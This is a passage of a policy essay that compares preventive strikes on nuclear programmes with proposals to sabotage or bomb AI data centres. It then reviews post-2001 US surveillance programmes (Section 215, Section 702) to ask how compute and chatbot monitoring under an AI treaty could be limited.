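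The clearest loss is knowledge of how much uranium Iran has and where it is, which the world roughly knew before June 2025. Governments must now rely on their own intelligence, as they did over Iraq after the inspectors left in 1998. The 2015 agreement had kept the stockpile small and visible without killing anyone. Its main limits would have expired by the early 2030s, so it might only have postponed the same confrontation, but the delay would have been longer than most estimates of the delay from the 2025 bombing.

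Supporters of the strikes also expect them to discourage other countries. The Hill's *Trump's bombs won't solve the nuclear proliferation problem* quotes Matthew Kroenig's argument that leaders must now reckon with a devastating confrontation with the Pentagon if they start an illegal weapons programme, but disputes it. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) finds that Iran's ability to build a bomb failed to deter attack, and that Iran became less secure between 2023 and 2025 as that ability grew. Some countries may respond by staying well away from the bomb, but others may draw the opposite lesson and try to finish one, because nobody has bombed North Korea since it finished its weapons.

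### Threatening data centres

In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in Time magazine that governments enforce a worldwide halt to large training runs. He argued that if a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of chips, the others should be willing to destroy the cluster in an airstrike. He also wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. The strike would be the last step in enforcing a treaty, as it is in the model treaty that he and Nate Soares later published.

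In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a scheme called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which needs no treaty. If one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might start by spying, then have an insider quietly spoil a training run, then openly launch cyberattacks on power supplies or cooling systems, and finally bomb data centres. The threat of sabotage should deter every state from trying. The paper recommends that rivals make these steps clear to each other, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that could show a project to be harmless.

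The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but the two depend on opposite conditions. Nuclear deterrence worked because each side had missiles, many of them on submarines, that the other could not destroy first. The AI version works only while each side's data centres are easy to destroy. A country could undermine it by hiding or burying its data centres, and every act of sabotage would give the target a reason to do so.

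The trigger is also less clear, because a nuclear launch is visible within minutes while a bid for AI dominance might look like ordinary commercial research. Two months before *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, Wang made his largely mistaken accusation about DeepSeek's chips. An error like that would be much more dangerous if governments had agreed to respond to such claims with sabotage.

Supporters can reply that a threat may work without being carried out. Iraq let inspectors back in during 2002 partly because American troops were gathering nearby, and fear of attack may explain why Iran stopped short of a bomb for so long. But nobody has yet bombed a nuclear-armed rival's weapons programme to stop it. The United States considered attacking China's programme before its first test in 1964 and decided against it. The United States and China are much more likely to use covert sabotage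 against each other than airstrikes.

Sabotage has had modest results too. Stuxnet, a computer worm that experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz around 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them within months.

### How a data centre differs from a reactor

| | Osirak in 1981 | Iran's enrichment plants in 2025 | Leading AI data centres |
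|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to find | Yes | Partly, since some were underground | Yes, at their present size |
| Number of targets | One | Several known sites | A few giant ones and many smaller ones |
| Civilian use | Research | Reactor fuel, according to Iran | Constant, for millions of customers |
| What survives a strike | The scientists and some fuel | The scientists and probably the uranium | The engineers, the methods and any copy of the model |

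The largest data centres would be easier to find than most nuclear sites, because they draw as much electricity as a city and satellites can see their cooling equipment. Bombers could destroy them, but enforcers of a halt would also have to find much smaller ones. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10²⁴ operations per training run. At the speeds that real training runs achieve, 1,000 H100 chips could exceed that limit in about a month. They would use about 1.4 megawatts, roughly as much as 1,000 American homes, and could fit in an ordinary warehouse. Enforcers cannot bomb a warehouse they have not found, and the attackers of Iraq's nuclear sites had the same problem in 1991.

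Bombing a data centre would release no radiation, and few people work in one. But many of its computers might be serving hospitals, banks or other ordinary customers at the time, whereas Osirak had no customers because it was not yet running.

Estimates of how quickly a country could recover vary widely. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI set up a cluster of 100,000 chips in a disused factory in 122 days. Gladstone AI, an American consultancy, reported in 2025 that an attack costing about $20,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months to a year. Recovery would depend on spare chips and on electrical equipment such as transformers, which can take years to arrive. A country under chip export controls would find the chips especially hard to replace.

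The model itself is easier to save. Developers store copies every few hours during training, in case a machine fails. If one copy is in another building, a strike would destroy the hardware and perhaps a day of training. This is a little like bombing Natanz after somebody has moved the uranium, except that a model can be in many places at once.

Attackers would therefore do best to strike early, before there was a model worth copying. But their evidence would be weakest then, because they would be bombing a data centre over what its owner might do with it. Kreps and Fuhrmann found the same conflict between effectiveness and legitimacy in strikes on nuclear facilities.

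Braut-Hegghammer's distinction suggests that enforcers would be tempted to use force where it worked best and the danger was least. The United States and China have the engineers, money and chips to recover from a strike, and a strong motive to hide whatever they built next. A small country that hosted foreign chips would be the easiest to attack and might well give up after one raid.

An attack on a treaty member would damage the treaty's monitoring. Inspectors of a halt would depend on permanent equipment inside data centres, and would know the sites' locations and workloads in detail. After an airstrike, the victim would have good reason to think that its declarations had helped the attacker choose targets, and every other member could conclude the same. Drafters could reduce this risk by forbidding attacks on monitored sites, much as India and Pakistan have forbidden attacks on each other's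 nuclear installations since 1991. Accepting inspection would then give a government some protection from attack, which Iran's declared plants did not have in June 2025.

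## Do emergency surveillance powers get withdrawn? The United States since 2001

A treaty on AI training would require governments to monitor activity abroad and collect records about their own companies and citizens. The United States after 2001 is a well-documented test of whether a government gives up such powers. Within weeks of the 11 September attacks, President George W. Bush secretly allowed the NSA to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk and to intercept some international calls and emails without warrants. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. The warrantless interception led to a law authorizing such surveillance. That law lapsed in June 2026, but the surveillance continues.

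### The ratchet thesis

The economist Robert Higgs described the ratchet in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of the growth of American government. During a war or a depression the public demands action, and the government takes powers it could not have won in normal times. Afterwards it gives some of them back, but it ends up with more than it would have had without the crisis.

The US government gave up some of its First World War powers and kept others. It took over the railways in December 1917 and returned them to their owners in 1920. But the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 stayed in force, and President Franklin Roosevelt used it in March 1933 to close every bank in the country, although the United States was at peace. Higgs thought that officials and businesses who gain from an emergency power defend it afterwards, and that courts turn emergency rulings into precedents.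 Above all, he thought people get used to powers that once alarmed them.

Growth alone does not prove a ratchet. Suppose an agency has 100 employees and would have grown to 110 in ten years without a crisis. Instead, a crisis takes it to 200, and it then shrinks to 150 by the end of the ten years. The ratchet is the 40 employees above 110, not the 50 above 100. If the agency had shrunk to 110, there would be no ratchet, even though it would still be larger than before the crisis.

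### Every American's phone records

The phone records showed which number had called which, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. In 2006 the Bush administration began relying on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress had passed six weeks after the attacks, as the legal basis for collecting them. Section 215 let the FBI ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, for business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The government argued that all call records were relevant, because investigators could not know in advance which ones they would need. The court agreed and renewed its order about every 90 days. None of its judges wrote an opinion explaining why the collection was legal until August 2013.

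An analyst needed a reasonable suspicion that a phone number had links to terrorism before looking it up. The analyst could then see the number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If every number had 75 contacts and none overlapped, one search would reach 75 + 75² + 75³ numbers, or about 428,000. The NSA looked up fewer than 300 starting numbers in 2012.

Section 215 had an expiry date, which Congress extended several times up to 2011. Most members did not know how the government was interpreting the section. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden, who did know, asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least not wittingly. On 5 June The Guardian published the first of the documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked.

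Officials responded that the NSA's programmes had helped to stop 54 terrorist plots. Only about a dozen of those cases involved the phone records, and most involved another NSA programme. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a bipartisan agency whose members had access to classified files and officials, published its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* in 2014. Its main finding, excerpted in beSpacific's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Issues Report*, was that the phone records had not made "a concrete difference" to any investigation of a threat to the United States.

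The best evidence for the programme was the case of a San Diego taxi driver who had sent $8,500 to al-Shabaab, a Somali extremist group. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him without the programme. In 2020, the federal court hearing his appeal said that officials' public claims about the programme's role did not match the classified record.

Two of the board's five members disagreed with its recommendation to end the programme. They thought the programme was lawful and that counting plots was too narrow a test of its value, because the records could also quickly show that a foreign plot had no American connection. That reassurance is useful, but it is a modest benefit for a programme that collected the records of a whole country.

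In May 2015 the Second Circuit (2015), a federal appeals court in New York, held that Section 215 did not authorise the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. The Intercept (2015) reported that the judges described the government's reading of "relevant" as "unprecedented and unwarranted". Less than a month later Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which left the records with the phone companies and required the NSA to get a court order to search them from a particular starting point, such as a phone number.

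The narrower programme did not work well either. In 2018 the NSA collected 434 million records from orders on just 11 targets. The agency also found that companies had been sending it data it had no right to, so it deleted three years of records and shut the programme down in early 2019. According to Setzer's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report*, 15 intelligence reports used the records, and two of them gave the FBI information it did not already have. One led agents to check a person and take no further action, and the other led them to open an investigation. Congress could not agree on an extension, and Section 215 expired on 15 March 2020.

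This case fits the ratchet thesis poorly, since the bulk collection has ended. But some of the power survives in other forms. When Section 215 expired, an older and narrower law on business records came back into force, and investigations already under way could continue under Section 215. Agencies can also buy data on Americans from commercial brokers without a court order. The main reason for caution about this case is that the programme ran for 14 years and its withdrawal began with an illegal leak.

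### What Section 702 collects

The interception of calls and emails had a different fate. The New York Times revealed it in December 2005, and in 2008 Congress replaced it with Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification that sets out whom the agencies may target and how they will handle what they collect. The surveillance court can approve it for up to a year. The agencies then order phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad, without a judge's approval for each person.

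The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 a year earlier. In 2013 there were about 89,000. Congress also widened the law's reach in 2024. It added foreign drug trafficking to the subjects that count as foreign intelligence and allowed the government to compel help from what Goitein (2026), a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, called "a dizzying range" of American companies.

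When a target writes to an American, the agencies keep both sides of the exchange, and the FBI can search the collection for that American by name or email address without a warrant. The FBI's own rules require a reason to expect that a search will find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. In April 2022 the surveillance court described more than 278,000 searches that broke the rules. *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter by Locke Step, says the people searched for included protesters arrested after the killing of George Floyd, suspects in the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol, and 19,000 donors to a congressional candidate. The FBI said the violations happened before it tightened its procedures in 2021.

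Congress wrote the tighter procedures into law in 2024. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), an official fact sheet, reports that the FBI's searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, and that 98.9 percent of those auditors reviewed followed the rules. If that rate held for all the searches in 2025, about 80 were improper. Goitein replies that the FBI has not tracked all its searches, so the real number may be much higher. Even so, this is a large reduction in the programme's most intrusive use, and it happened while the number of foreign targets kept rising.

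### Is Section 702 worth having?

The evidence that Section 702 is valuable is much better than it was for the phone records. Later in 2014 the same oversight board reviewed it, again with access to secret files, and found about 30 cases in which the programme had first revealed an unknown terrorist or plot. The best known is the case of Najibullah Zazi, who planned to bomb the New York subway in 2009. The NSA was watching the email account of an al-Qaeda contact in Pakistan when Zazi wrote to it for help with his explosives.

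Officials defending Section 702 now cite rival states and hackers more than terrorists. According to the fact sheet, Section 702 supplies 95 percent of the FBI's technical reporting on cyber threats, 77 percent each on Russia and Iran, and 53 percent on China. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) notes that the government has said more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. A Brookings (2026) commentary says the law has saved lives.

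The percentages measure how often agencies use the information, not how often it changes an outcome. The officials who publish them also want Congress to renew the law, and the 2013 claim about 54 plots is a reason to discount such claims until outsiders have checked them. But the board did check Section 702, and it judged the program valuable soon after judging the phone records nearly worthless. The dispute in Congress is mostly about whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the data for information about Americans, and few members want to stop the collection. The board's 30 cases offer little evidence on the warrant question because they began with foreign targets.

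### A law that lapsed without stopping anything

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. According to Mondaq, Republican holdouts and Democrats in the House defeated both an 18-month extension without changes and a five-year extension with some changes. Congress then extended the section by ten days and, on the last of those days, by another 45 (The Washington Times, 2026). The table lists the votes that followed the first defeats.

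| Date in 2026 | Chamber | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April | House | Renewal until April 2029 | Passed, 235–191 |
| 30 April | House | 45-day extension | Passed, 261–111 |
| 5 June | Senate | Taking up the House's renewal | Failed, 47–52 |
| 11 June | House | Three-week extension | Failed, 198–218 |

Privacy was only part of the reason the last extension failed. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reports that Democrats who had long supported the programme turned against the extension when Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official loyal to him, as acting director of national intelligence. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said that giving Pulte the power to search for Americans would be like handing a machine gun to a five-year-old. Nineteen Republicans also voted no, and at least one cited the lack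 of a warrant requirement. The law lapsed on 12 June, and Congress had not restored it by early December.

The collection continued because the surveillance court had approved a new one-year certification in March. Under the 2008 law, any order in force when Section 702 ends stays valid until the order itself expires, and the Brennan Center calculates that the current one will expire on 17 March 2027. Companies still have to obey, and the law still protects them from lawsuits if they do. Himes said in June that no court had tested whether orders could outlast Section 702, but the Congressional Research Service points out that in 2008 the surveillance court enforced an order under similar wording after an earlier temporary law had expired.

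Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence since the summer, told Congress in November that the lapse of Section 702 had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. He still wants a quick renewal, in case companies begin refusing to cooperate, and he and two other senior officials have asked for one by 9 December. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, describes a push to add the renewal to the annual defence bill. Members would then have to vote on the whole bill, probably without a separate vote on warrants. Himes wants to act before January because, he warned Republicans, a Democratic Congress would pass "a very different 702". Wyden told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before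 New Congress*, that he has never felt so close to real reform.

Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reports fears that the defence bill could fail for the first time in decades because of divisions over the Iran war and its cost. If Congress does nothing by March, the agencies will need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. An executive order might fill the gap. In June two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to draft one if necessary.

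Section 702 fits the ratchet thesis better than the phone records do. A secret emergency programme became a law, which then expanded to cover more people, more companies and subjects other than terrorism. But the agencies would probably have won something like it without the attacks. The 1978 act required individual court orders for much surveillance inside the United States, and by the 2000s many foreigners' emails passed through American companies' computers, so the NSA would have asked Congress to change the law anyway. The ratchet is the difference between Section 702 and the law that a calmer Congress would have passed, which might have required a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications.

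### What people stopped reading

Surveillance can also change the behaviour of people whom nobody is investigating. In *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney looked for this effect in the monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects that the Department of Homeland Security associated with terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs. He compared the 17 months before the disclosures of June 2013 with the 15 months beginning that June. Views fell by 20 to 30 percent, depending on the measure. They had been rising before the disclosures and declined afterwards, and Wikipedia as a whole did not show the same break.

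The timing and the comparison make it likely that the disclosures caused some of the fall, but its size is less certain. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 sent many people to articles about terrorism shortly before the disclosures, which would exaggerate any drop after them. The sample was small and the articles had readers worldwide, so the figures do not show how Americans behaved. They also cannot show whether the missing readers were students, journalists or merely curious, or whether people read about the same things elsewhere. Another study, by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, found a smaller fall in Google searches for words that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

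### Why screening everyone finds mostly innocent people

Suppose a government screens 300 million people, of whom 300 are plotting an attack. The system detects 99 percent of plotters and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 297 plotters and about 300,000 innocent people. Despite the low error rates, only about one in 1,000 flagged people would be a plotter.

Investigating everyone the system flagged might still be worthwhile. At ten hours per person, it would take 1,500 agents a year, a small number for stopping 297 attacks. But no real system is nearly so accurate, partly because there are too few plotters to learn from. A system that wrongly flagged 1 percent of people would flag 3 million innocent people and require 15,000 agents, more than the FBI has. AI could do much of the checking, which would reduce the number of agents needed but not the number of innocent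 people investigated.

A government can watch data centres much more easily because there are so few of them. The table uses the same 99 percent detection rate and assumes that three sites are breaking the rules. The last row covers a future in which a small cluster of chips is enough for a forbidden training run.

| What the government watches | Number | Guilty | Innocent flagged with 0.1% false alarms | Innocent flagged with 5% false alarms |
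|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 300 million | 300 | 300,000 | 15 million |
| Large data centres | 300 | 3 | 0.3 | 15 |
| Small clusters of chips | 30,000 | 3 | 30 | 1,500 |

With large data centres, even the poor test produces only about 18 alarms, three of them real. Inspectors could visit every flagged site, or skip the test and visit all 300. A false alarm about a data centre also usually does less harm than one about a person. The data centre's owner loses some time and perhaps some trade secrets, while the person may have police come to their home. A false alarm about a data centre could do more harm under a treaty whose members might respond with an airstrike.

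The advantage ends when a banned training run no longer needs a large site. At the pace of improvement that Scher and colleagues estimate, about 40 chips could do the work of 10,000 within five years. Tens of thousands of companies, universities and hospitals might own that many. Governments could postpone the problem by registering every advanced chip at the factory, since a few companies make them all, and counting chips is easier than judging intentions. Banning research into more efficient methods would also help, but enforcing the ban would require watching researchers.

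### Watching data centres and watching users

Three forms of AI monitoring are under discussion, and they differ in how much they reveal about individuals.

An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 required companies to tell the government about any AI training run above 10²⁶ operations. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed for the Korean War in 1950 and has renewed dozens of times since. The order put an emergency power to a new use, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Reports of this kind cover a handful of companies and contain nothing about the people who use their models, so they pose little risk to privacy.

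Cloud providers can check who rents their chips. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train powerful models. The export rule of November 2026 sets many similar requirements for data centres abroad. Hardly anyone rents hundreds of advanced chips for private reasons, so checks that apply only to large rentals affect businesses and few individuals.

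The danger is that the threshold stays fixed as conditions change. Since the early 1970s, American banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000. Nobody has adjusted that amount for inflation, though it was worth more than $70,000 in today's money when the rule began, and banks now file about 20 million of these reports a year. The November rule has the same weakness, because 75 chips that were ten times as fast as an H100 would reach its limit of about 750 H100s. Regulators could raise the limit as chips improve, but better methods also make each chip more useful for a forbidden run, so regulators will be under pressure to keep the limit where it is or lower it.

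Monitors inside chips could report a location, a total amount of computation or the computation itself. A location or a total reveals about as much as an electricity meter. Reporting the computation itself could expose what a hospital or a newspaper is doing with its computers, and Dean Ball's objection about security applies to it. It would also make surveillance harder to withdraw. Congress can repeal a law, but the monitoring circuit would stay in the chip for as long as anyone used it, and a later government could expand surveillance without asking anyone to install anything. The safest monitor is therefore one that is physically unable to report more than a location or a total.

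None of these measures would catch someone using a finished model to plan a crime. Someone would have to read what users type, and the base-rate problem returns because there are hundreds of millions of users and very few criminals. Developers already scan for misuse and close accounts. A legal duty to report suspicious users to the police would make this scanning more like Section 702, under which private companies collect communications and the government searches them. Section 702 may already reach conversations that foreigners have with American chatbots, since it covers foreigners who use American providers and Congress widened the definition of a provider in 2024. People ask chatbots about illnesses, legal troubles and politics, so a chilling effect like the one on Wikipedia would affect far more of their lives. Bostrom's preventive policing, in which everyone wears a camera, is the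 extreme form of watching users, and a treaty that only counts chips in large data centres is far less intrusive.

### Expiry dates, courts and audits

The two programmes had the same kinds of safeguard, with different results.

| Safeguard | Phone records | Section 702 |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Congress extended the law until the leak, then changed it in 2015 and let it lapse in 2020 | Pressure to renew brought new limits on the FBI in 2024. The 2026 lapse did not stop collection |
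| Secret court | Approved bulk collection for years | Exposed the 278,000 improper searches |
| Open courts | Ruled the programme unlawful two years after the leak | One judge found some FBI searches unconstitutional but allowed the evidence |
| Outside audit | Found almost no value | Found substantial value |

An expiry date forces a vote, but the vote is a useful check only if legislators know how the power is being used. Congress renewed Section 215 without that knowledge, and the same deadlines became powerful once the facts were public. Drafters of an AI monitoring law could require the government to publish its interpretation of the law, and an independent audit, some months before each renewal. They could also require the monitoring to stop when the law expires. Section 702 has a transition clause that lets surveillance continue for a time after expiry, which gives Congress time to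 think but removes much of the pressure to decide.

The surveillance court did well at catching the FBI breaking rules, because Justice Department auditors reported violations to it. It did badly at judging whether the rules themselves were lawful when it heard only the government's side. Since 2015 it has been able to appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government, and a court that reviews data centre inspections should have them from the start. AI has an advantage over counterterrorism here, because companies would know they were being inspected and could challenge an order themselves, whereas the people whose phone records the NSA held did not know about the collection.

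The audit produced the best information because it showed which programme was useful and which was not. But governments can easily neglect auditors. The oversight board had no members from January 2008 until August 2012, and its chairman took office a week before the first Snowden story. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, which left too few to issue reports. An AI auditor would need a fixed budget and members whom a president cannot remove at will, though American courts may not allow that protection.

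Expiry dates also create a problem specific to treaties. If American monitoring lapsed because Congress was arguing about an unrelated appointment, as it did in June, China would lose its assurance that the United States was keeping its promise, and might resume training. A transition clause like Section 702's would help here. Checks on large data centres, which reveal little about individuals, could therefore last as long as the treaty, while any power to inspect what users do could expire every two or three years, with no grace period.
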